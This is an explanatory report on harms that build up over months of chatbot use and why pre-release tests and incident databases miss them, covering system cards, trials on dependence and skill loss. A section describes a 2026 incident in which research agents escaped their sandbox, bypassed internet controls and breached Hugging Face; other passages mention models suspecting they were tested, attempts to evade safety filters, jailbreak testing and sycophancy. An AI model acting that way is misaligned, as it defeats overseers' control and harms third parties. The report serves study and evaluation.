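# Harms that build up over months of AI use, and why release tests and incident reports miss them

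## How AI models are tested before release and how harms are reported afterwards

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude can harm a person in a single exchange, for example by giving them dangerous instructions. Some researchers suspect that these models also cause harm slowly. A person who talks to a chatbot every day for months might come to depend on it, lose a skill through lack of practice or develop a false belief, and nobody reading the conversations would find a single reply that caused it. Researchers don't yet know how often such harms happen or, in some cases, whether they happen at all.

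Companies and governments have two main ways of catching harm from AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety evaluations (release tests) and usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. After release, companies, regulators and independent groups collect incident reports, which are records of specific harmful events linked to an AI system.

### Tests before release

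The simplest release test is a set of prompts (messages a user might send) and a rule for scoring the replies. People can do the scoring, but a set may run to thousands of conversations, so developers often use a second language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a typical case. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and added a test of emotional reliance, a grading model checked each reply against the company's content policy. The score was the share of replies that broke no rule. On the test set about self-harm instructions, it rose from 0.805 to 0.890, so about one reply in nine still failed. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary users would see failures less often.

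One message and one reply make a turn. In a multi-turn test, a person or another model plays the user and keeps the conversation going, and the results sometimes differ from those of single-turn tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, also developed by Anthropic. The newer model gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when the requests were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic judged the two models broadly comparable overall and released the newer one.

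Developers also use red-teamers, people or automated systems that try to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network if it were unrestricted. For some of these tests, developers use a "helpful-only" version of the model, without its safeguards.

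OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with what was then the most capable model it had broadly released. For the everyday safety categories, the company based its test conversations on difficult cases from real use, because recent models had scored almost perfectly on an older, easier set. The main measure was the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran these tests without the finished product's extra filters, and checked separately whether Astra refused harmless requests.

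Release tests can cover more than isolated questions and answers. Some of the Astra tests spread the evidence over a whole conversation. In a group of cases on self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals the user's intention, so the model has to infer it from context and calm the situation. OpenAI ran these cases again with a feature that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

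The first kind of jailbreak test used a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and hacking, which OpenAI assembled from the output of attacker models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so that Astra could not pass just because it had been trained against that attacker. In the second kind, automated attackers read the model's answers and changed tactics over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If a model resists each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability pⁿ. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would therefore pass a test of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, because attackers that learn from each failure do not make independent attempts, but it shows why a model can score well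 on single prompts and poorly against an attacker that keeps trying.

In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a multi-turn test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations held over a million messages, or about 20 each. That is a substantial chat, but a real user could finish one in an evening. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases such as role-play about suicide.

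Capability results matter for release because developers tie them to thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. OpenAI's scheme, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards against both misuse and harmful action by the model itself.

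Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two of the policy's thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic found it hard to decide with full confidence whether Opus 5 had crossed the lower threshold, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters and controls on who may bypass them. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the higher threshold.

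A threshold decision can also lead a company to sell one model as two products, as Anthropic did with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, and outsiders contributed particular assessments. For the Fable and Mythos 5.2 release, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR as outside testers. It also reports that both 5.2 models, more often than any other recent Claude model, produced text voicing suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Six days after publishing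 Astra's card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Reports after release

Once a model is in use, its developer monitors it, mostly with automated systems. OpenAI keeps tracking its everyday safety categories after launch. It also runs automated monitoring on all external use in which Astra operates tools, looking for actions that depart from what people intended. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 in the same way. The monitoring caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. This kind of monitoring counts single outputs that a person or classifier can label as bad.

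Developers can also turn user complaints into new tests. For example, OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has a section on performance in cases that users flagged.

Outside the companies, volunteers and public bodies keep incident databases. The AI Incident Database is a public archive. Anyone can submit a case, which its editors then review. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases from the news. An entry typically gives the date, the system involved, the company behind it, who was harmed, and links to press coverage. Someone must notice an event and connect it with an AI system before anyone can make an entry.

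California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to public authorities. The two laws define these incidents differently. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that its compliance framework covers the California act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### An incident in July 2026

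An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how testing and reporting work when the harm is sudden. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models, which were working as agents that carried out long tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an unreleased, highly capable research model running with reduced safeguards.

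OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents had carried out the attack, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) compiled from an OpenAI talk at a security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel certain login credentials. It discovered that it was responsible only when it learned that those credentials had already been cancelled.

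OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its understanding of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, assessed the models' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and the two groups published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

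The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's report described several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The company had missed these signs or failed to act on them. Although the problem had built up over time, the investigators could work back from a break-in with a known date and victim, and within about six weeks they had traced the path that led to it. The findings were then used in release testing. Before staff could use Astra internally, it had to pass new alignment evaluations that could block its deployment.

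### Terms from research on people

Release tests measure models, while most evidence about what happens to users comes from studies that use methods from medicine and psychology.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different conditions by chance. For example, a coin toss might decide which of 200 students get a chatbot for a term. The students who don't get one are the control group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot or from luck.

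Suppose that the control group then averages 70 points in an exam taken without the chatbot, and the chatbot group 68. Whether two points is a lot depends on how widely students' scores vary anyway. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The result is an effect size known as Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

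With a standard deviation of 10 points, d is 2/10, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the control group scored above the chatbot group's average, where 50% would mean no difference. A difference this small is hard to notice in any one student, but it could still matter across a whole country's schools.

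Because a difference between groups can arise by luck, researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. They usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repeated studies. With 100 students in each group, the interval around the two-point difference runs from about −0.8 to 4.8. It includes zero, so the chatbot may have made no difference. Detecting an effect this small takes a larger study. With 1,000 students in each group, the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 2.9, which excludes zero.

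A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over time, with or without random assignment. It can show that heavy use came before a decline, which a single survey cannot. But without random assignment, something else may have caused both. For example, losing a job may well lead someone to talk to a chatbot more and also make them unhappier.

The background rate is how often an outcome occurs among people who were not exposed to the suspected cause. It matters for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, which OpenAI says has more than one billion users a week. If a harmful outcome affects one person in 100,000 in a given week for reasons unconnected with AI, it will affect about 10,000 of those users every week. Each will have a recent chat history, and a few of those histories will look alarming. Nobody can tell from these cases alone whether ChatGPT raised the number.

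Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views when this is unwarranted. For example, a model may drop a correct answer because the user objects, or praise a bad business plan. A tester can catch sycophancy in a single reply, but learning how a year of it affects a person requires the kinds of study just described.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in what is known about the full range of such conversations. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) argue that evaluations before release typically examine individual prompts and responses, while some effects appear only through repeated use. Their description only partly fits the multi-turn tests of Astra and Opus 5.5. Theirs is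 a position paper without data, so it gives a reason to look for such effects but no evidence that they occur. If they do occur, which of them would release tests and incident reports both miss?

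## What separates acute harm from cumulative harm

A harm is acute if someone could trace it to one interaction with an AI system and it would not have happened without that interaction. For example, a chatbot tells a user that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes put the user in hospital. A harm is cumulative if it results from a history of use and no interaction would have caused it alone. For example, someone who lets a chatbot write all their emails for two years may find that they can no longer write a difficult one themselves.

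"One interaction" could mean a single reply or a whole conversation, and some harms are acute under one definition but cumulative under the other. The session, an uninterrupted period of conversation, is a more useful unit because a tester can reproduce one in an afternoon, but can't reproduce two years of them.

### A model of a changing user

Let s(t) be the state in which a person begins session t: their skills, beliefs and attachments. Let x(t) be what happens in the session. The state at the start of the next session is then

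s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

where f is the rule by which a session changes a person. After three sessions the state is f(f(f(s(0), x(0)), x(1)), x(2)), so it depends on the starting point and on everything that happened since.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version, in which a person's state can include competence, judgement, reliance on AI, learned biases and their sense of how well they are doing. Researchers can't observe all of this directly, so they have to measure parts of it, for example with an exam taken without AI. The framework also separates the person's state from the result of the task. For example, a student can hand in a better essay while becoming a slightly worse writer.

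People also change without AI, because they practise, forget and grow older. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore define the effect of a history as a difference between two end states:

effect = state after this history − state after an alternative history

The alternative could be a life without AI, or the same chatbot giving hints instead of answers. Since nobody experiences both the actual use and the alternative, a study can only estimate the average difference between groups of people.

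Suppose a student's writing score starts at 100 and falls by 0.2% each time a chatbot writes an essay for them. After 200 essays the score is 100 × 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67. The student has lost about a third of the original score, although no single essay lowered it by more than 0.2 points.

In this example only the number of essays matters, but order can matter too. Someone who drafts an argument and then asks for criticism may learn more than someone who reads the chatbot's version first and then drafts, even if the two sessions are otherwise alike. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, notes that a system with memory adapts to its user, so two people who began with the same chatbot may be using quite different ones after hundreds of exchanges. It recommends measuring how often, how long and how intensely people use a chatbot, and how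 they space that use over time. Exposure includes all of these, as well as how strongly the system showed the behaviour in question. An experiment with one ten-minute chat therefore has almost no exposure to study.

### Taking away one session

The model can be used to test whether a harm is acute or cumulative. The test is whether the harm would remain if one session were deleted from the history that led to it and the others were left as they were. The hospital visit is an acute harm because nobody would have gone to hospital without the session about cleaning products. The student's harm is cumulative, since removing any one of the 200 essays would only raise the score from 67.0 to 67.1.

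The test gives the wrong answer when a harm has a threshold. Suppose the student needs 67.1 to pass a course, and fails after delegating 200 essays but would have passed after delegating 199. Deleting any one of the 200 sessions would remove the harm, so each would look like its sole cause. The test makes the opposite error when a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice in two sessions, because deleting either one leaves the harm in place and so neither looks like a cause.

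A second question, whether one session alone would have caused the harm, deals with both problems. A single delegated essay leaves the score at 99.8, so the failed course is a cumulative harm. Either session with the dangerous advice would have done the harm alone, so that harm is acute.

Sessions that change what happens later are harder to deal with. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of someone who catches a chatbot in a serious error and checks its sources from then on. Without that session, all the later ones would have gone differently, so deleting it and leaving them "as they were" describes a history that could not have occurred. But if everything after the deleted session is allowed to change, almost any harm depends on the first session, since a person who had never tried a chatbot would not have come to rely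 on one.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, worked out the mathematics of one such feedback. A person has skill k, between 0 and 1, and hands a share r of their tasks to an AI with skill a. Two equations describe how skill and reliance change:

dk/dt = k(1 − k) × [(1 − r)(1 − k) − d·r·k]

dr/dt = c·r(1 − r) × [(1 − k)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, people build skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by delegating them, at a rate set by d. In the second, people delegate more when the AI's expected errors are smaller than their own, and c sets how quickly they adjust.

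If reliance stayed fixed, skill would settle at one level, which is 0.54 when d = 2 and 30% of tasks are delegated. When reliance can adapt, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with everything delegated. If d is still 2 and a person's skill equals the AI's, at 0.5, the outcome depends on whether they start by delegating more or less than one third of tasks. Someone who starts at 30% ends up fully skilled, and someone who starts at 40% loses the skill altogether. Near that threshold, one impressive session could change which outcome a person reaches. The session would do no harm by itself, so the eventual loss is still cumulative, but it would matter far more than the other sessions.

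Huang and Vishnoi's model shows that a person can gain from AI at first and later perform worse than if they had never used it, even though at each point they were only responding to which option seemed to work better. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data about people, and its outcomes are too extreme to be forecasts. Without AI, for example, everyone in the model eventually reaches perfect skill.

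### Harms that look cumulative

A small acute risk can become a large one through repetition. Suppose that each conversation has a probability p of going badly wrong, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing acute harm, a person who has 1,000 conversations has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmed. Among a million such users, about 1,000 would be harmed. That is a serious problem, but each of those people could identify the conversation that harmed them, and their thousandth conversation was no more dangerous than their first.

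A tester can find this sort of failure by running more conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs n conversations, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p is the probability of failure in each conversation. For small p, n is close to 3/p, which here is about three million. Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact value, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 patients that is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's appearance in the medical literature to 1975.

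Transluce's 50,000 simulated conversations come to about 650 for each model variant. If one variant had shown no failures of a certain kind, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates above about one in 200.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied "and for how long". The length of the study is what matters for cumulative harm. If a harm appears only after 200 sessions with the same person, a tester who starts every conversation with a new simulated user has no chance of seeing it, even after three million conversations. In terms of the model, the tester has tried many values of x but has never moved far from s(0).

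Harm can also be delayed without being cumulative. Suppose a chatbot gives someone wrong advice about a tax return, and the penalty comes two years later. The delay makes the cause harder to find, but the penalty would not have happened without that one session.

Other harms are spread thinly across society. If a million people each ask a chatbot one question before an election and all get answers tilted slightly the same way, the result could change, even if none of them has a history of use or is noticeably worse off. This effect adds up across people, whereas cumulative harm adds up within one person's life. The two can occur together, and some researchers use one term for both, but they need different evidence. For example, a study that follows individuals for a year might not detect the effect on the election.

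A model may also behave worse near the end of a long conversation, for instance because its safeguards weaken. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit in which language models played users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risk tended to build up over several turns, without any one catastrophic reply. Other language models judged the conversations, so the audit can't establish how real patients would have fared. This kind of harm is acute when the unit is a whole session, though it would be cumulative if the unit were a single reply. Testers can look for it by running longer conversations.

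A long conversation differs from a series of conversations spread over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, describes a hypothetical user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. The mentions might reflect curiosity if they all come in one conversation, but they are more worrying if they come over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text may be about the same. A system that measures time only by the amount of text could not tell the two cases apart.

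### Three difficult cases

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides by people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months, and notes that the reports do not establish causation. Several explanations could fit such a case. The chatbot might have said something in the last conversation that would have endangered any user in a crisis, which would be acute harm. Months of conversations might have drawn the person away from friends and deepened their despair, which would be cumulative harm. Or the person might have been seriously ill for other reasons and have died without the chatbot too, in which case the conversations would show signs of the illness without having caused it.

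The history and the last conversation may also have contributed to the death together. A reply that would not have harmed the person in January could be dangerous to them in June, because the person has changed. In the model's notation, f(s(0), x) is harmless and f(s(150), x) is not. Deleting the last session would suggest that the harm was acute, while keeping only that session would suggest that it was cumulative. It makes more sense to say that such a death has both an acute and a cumulative part. A better reply at the end might have saved the person's life, but it would not have undone the harm of the preceding months.

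Deskilling means losing an ability, so the term doesn't cover a student who never learns to write. The student may even improve a little each year. The harm is visible only in comparison with the writer the student would otherwise have become, which is why Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues compare two histories instead of a before and an after. Beginners are also the most vulnerable in Huang and Vishnoi's model, because the less skill a person starts with, the less they can delegate before they end up on the losing path.

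The student's essays will almost certainly get worse if the chatbot is taken away, just as a carpenter works more slowly without a power saw, so a decline alone isn't evidence of this harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish the loss of a useful tool from a change in the person who used it. A fair check would compare the student's unaided essays with those of similar students who learned without the chatbot.

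Good results with the tool can hide the problem from experts as well. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI system that helped cancer specialists plan radiation treatment at a hospital group with five sites. Planning became 15% faster and the specialists reported more confidence. After a few months, some said that they were approving plans too quickly and that their intuition was "rusting". The researchers call such effects asymptomatic because the usual performance measures do not detect them. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of what the specialists noticed than of how much skill they lost.

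The third case is a lonely person who feels better after each evening with a chatbot but worse each month. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each conversation lifts the person's mood by one point until bedtime. It also replaces a phone call to a friend, and the gradual loss of that friendship lowers the person's usual mood by 0.1 points per evening. After 30 evenings, the usual mood is three points lower. If the company had asked every night whether the conversation helped, the person would have truthfully answered yes all 30 times.

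This harm is cumulative by the removal test, because skipping one phone call seldom ends a friendship. But the same monthly decline could also occur because the friend moved away. In that case, the person would be lonelier than before, but the chatbot may have made them less lonely than they would have been without it.

### How researchers classify long-term harms

Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that "become more pronounced, or only surface" as people use a system for longer. They list ten such effects in four groups.

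| Group | Effect | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person | The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, which strengthens the bond |
| Social and emotional | Emotional dependence and less contact with people | Social habits shift only with sustained use |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills that the AI now exercises for the user | The effects of missed practice add up |
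| Cognitive | Too much trust in the AI's answers | Habit makes users worse at judging when to trust it |
| Beliefs and values | Reinforcement of delusions | A model may respond safely in a short exchange but not after a long history |
| Beliefs and values | Convergence of political or moral views | Small shifts add up over many sessions |
| Beliefs and values | Persuasion spread over many sessions | Each session contains too little pressure for a detector to notice |
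| Beliefs and values | Drift in goals and values | The change shows only over long periods |
| Clinical | New or worsened mental health problems | The escalation shows only across a series of sessions |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | The amount of use grows |

The list is a useful set of things to look for, but it is broader than cumulative harm. An effect that becomes "more pronounced" with time could be a small acute risk that people run more often. Someone can trust a wrong answer too much on the first day. Convergence of views is partly a change in society, and persuasion spread over time is something the system does, which may not change anyone's mind.

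The evidence behind the entries is also uneven. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies including one from 2008 on satellite navigation. For persuasion spread over many sessions, they cite a single study, which they describe elsewhere as focused on manipulation within a session. The effect is plausible, but that study does not document it.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) sorts harms to people's emotional lives by timescale. A single-turn harm comes from one wrongful output, such as a reply that makes a crisis worse. A multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure to outputs that a reviewer might not fault individually. A long-term harm changes how people feel and judge in general, including what they expect of others, often without their noticing.

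Single-turn harm is acute and long-term harm is cumulative, but multi-turn harm is harder to classify. Developers' multi-turn tests stay within one conversation, while Ifländer and colleagues also use the term for much longer processes. Their examples include over-dependence on a chatbot and the case of a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown her more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. Their summary table puts multi-turn and long-term harms in the same column. The number of sessions would make a clearer boundary, since it determines whether a tester can reproduce the exposure.

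The classification also includes harm to people who never used the system. If a chatbot keeps telling someone they are right in every quarrel with their partner, the partner may suffer as well. The user might still report being happy with the chatbot.

### The comparison with social media

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people working on AI safety systematically underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper calls this trajectory neglect and warns against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. Evaluators can make the same mistake with a multi-turn test if they grade only the final answer.

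Li and colleagues illustrate the thesis with an invented example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other. Li and colleagues say the example is not evidence of how chatbots behave.

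They give three reasons why such a process is easy to miss. Anyone inspecting a log can find a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence may leave no comparable record. If a user becomes isolated, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation or may be how the user copes with it. Researchers also have to decide, before measuring anything, which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline.

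Li and colleagues use social media as a precedent for cumulative harm. Moderators can check every post in a feed and find nothing wrong, yet the feed may show a teenager little except other people's bodies and holidays. They also cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. The study measured what people posted, not how angry they felt.

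Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot could tighten this loop because it can write a new answer to the user's latest objection instead of choosing among existing posts. It may remember what the user said last month. It may also help the same person with work, shopping and a failing marriage, and carry information from one to another. Nobody has yet compared the size of the effects.

The effects of social media are disputed, which weakens it as a precedent. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. If AI follows the same pattern, an average effect close to zero could hide a harmed minority, though it could also mean that most users are fine. The analogy is a good reason to study repeated AI use, but it is not a reliable way to predict the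 effects.

### When a change counts as harm

So far the state model describes only change, which is often what people want from a chatbot. Someone who becomes more confident over six months of use, or abandons a mistaken belief, has changed for the better. For this reason, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call their measure "descriptive rather than normative". Li and colleagues also acknowledge this limit and ask researchers to specify which outcome they regard as adverse, so that others can challenge the choice.

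Some terms for cumulative harms already specify what makes the change harmful. Dependence means that a person's desire for the system persists or grows without matching enjoyment or benefit, or that use displaces other parts of life. Belief drift means gradual movement in a direction the evidence does not support. Deskilling is not harmful by definition, because losing a skill can be a reasonable trade. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the person, or someone who relies on them, will need the skill without the tool. Few people regret being unable to do long division by hand, but a doctor who can no longer read a scan when the software fails can put patients at risk.

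Ifländer and colleagues count an effect as harm if it sets back a person's psychological well-being, emotional autonomy or ability to manage their own emotions, whether or not the person recognises it. They reject the user's own opinion as the standard. Relying on that opinion respects people's right to run their own lives, but it can miss harm to a lonely person who is grateful for the AI's company every evening, or to someone who has slowly stopped caring about friendship and so doesn't report missing it. Ifländer and colleagues compare the problem to adaptive preferences, the philosophers' term for wants that people have adjusted to their circumstances.

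A chatbot may well do hidden harm to users who are content with it, but this argument is dangerous if researchers rely on it too freely. If they count both complaints and contentment as evidence of harm, no finding could show that a chatbot was harmless. The argument also lets outsiders overrule adults about what is good for them.

Asking users at a different time only partly solves the problem. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that a person's idea of harm can change as they gain experience with a system. A user who was happy with a system in March but regrets using it in September may have recognized a harm that was there all along, or may just have changed their mind.

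A workable standard can combine these ideas. Before a study starts, researchers choose an outcome that participants say they care about, such as seeing friends or being able to write without help. They measure it outside the chatbot and also ask participants how they feel. They count a worse result as harm only if participants would have done better under a realistic alternative. For the lonely person, the evenings with the chatbot may have done harm if the alternative was talking to a friend on the phone, but they may have helped if the alternative was being alone.

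## Dependence and effects on relationships

The lonely person in the last example enjoyed every evening with the chatbot. Someone who is becoming dependent may enjoy the evenings less and less but still want more of them. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the desire to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them.

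A single session can show how much someone likes a chatbot at first, but researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to find out whether they come to like it less while wanting it more.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, paid participants to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

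The team made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, and assigned them to participants at random. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm ones joked, expressed feelings and interest in the user, and claimed to have had experiences.

To make the versions, the team altered the model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its reply from them. From about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the team computed a further list of numbers, v, that pushes the model from one kind of reply towards the other. This is a steering vector. While the model ran, they added a multiple of it:

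new activations = old activations + λv

The multiplier λ set how strongly the model was steered, with values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero, participants got the ordinary model. The team steered the model instead of prompting it because users can talk a chatbot out of a prompted personality. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

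After the first conversation, participants rated the two warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold, relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues say developers typically collect the preferences they train models on after one chat. A developer who compared these versions that way would have overestimated how much people would prefer the warm ones a month later.

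To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants every Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness, which they call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Over the same month, participants' sense that the AI understood them declined, again faster with the warmer versions. On average, people became sadder about leaving a warm chatbot while finding it less engaging and less understanding, which fits the definition of dependence in a mild form.

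The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than steady growth over four weeks. Sadness at an ending is also only a rough sign of wanting. The researchers set the number of sessions, so participants could not show that they wanted more by using the chatbot more.

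The researchers included one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation for no extra pay. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36). But people who used the coldest version also said goodbye quite often, and overall, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those who used the relationship-avoiding ones.

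Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at the warmest setting (λ = 1), perhaps because people found it off-putting. Half the participants had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed that it did, but were hardly more attached to it than the other participants were to theirs. This is evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' idea that memory strengthens the bond.

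### One conversation compared with a month

Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 other people had only one session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Among the daily users, those with relationship-seeking versions said they were 5.8 points more likely, out of 100, to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had one session, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The difference in belief that AI systems really are conscious was 4.9 points after a month of use and 0.9 after one session. A release test that gave each person one session would probably have missed both effects.

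The comparison between the two trials is less reliable than the comparisons within each. The researchers recruited participants from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one session or many. Daily users answered the questions straight after their last conversation, while the others had gone a month without the AI, so an effect that fades within weeks would look the same as an effect that needs repetition. To tell them apart, a trial would need a third group who used the AI for a month, stopped, and answered the questions a month later.

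### Counting people with signs of dependence

An average can hide differences in how individuals change. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, and grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. This does not show that nearly a quarter of chatbot users are dependent, because the figure includes people who spent the month with the cold versions and counts anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, even very slightly.

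The difference between the randomly assigned groups tells us more. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine for how many people must receive a treatment before one more of them is harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

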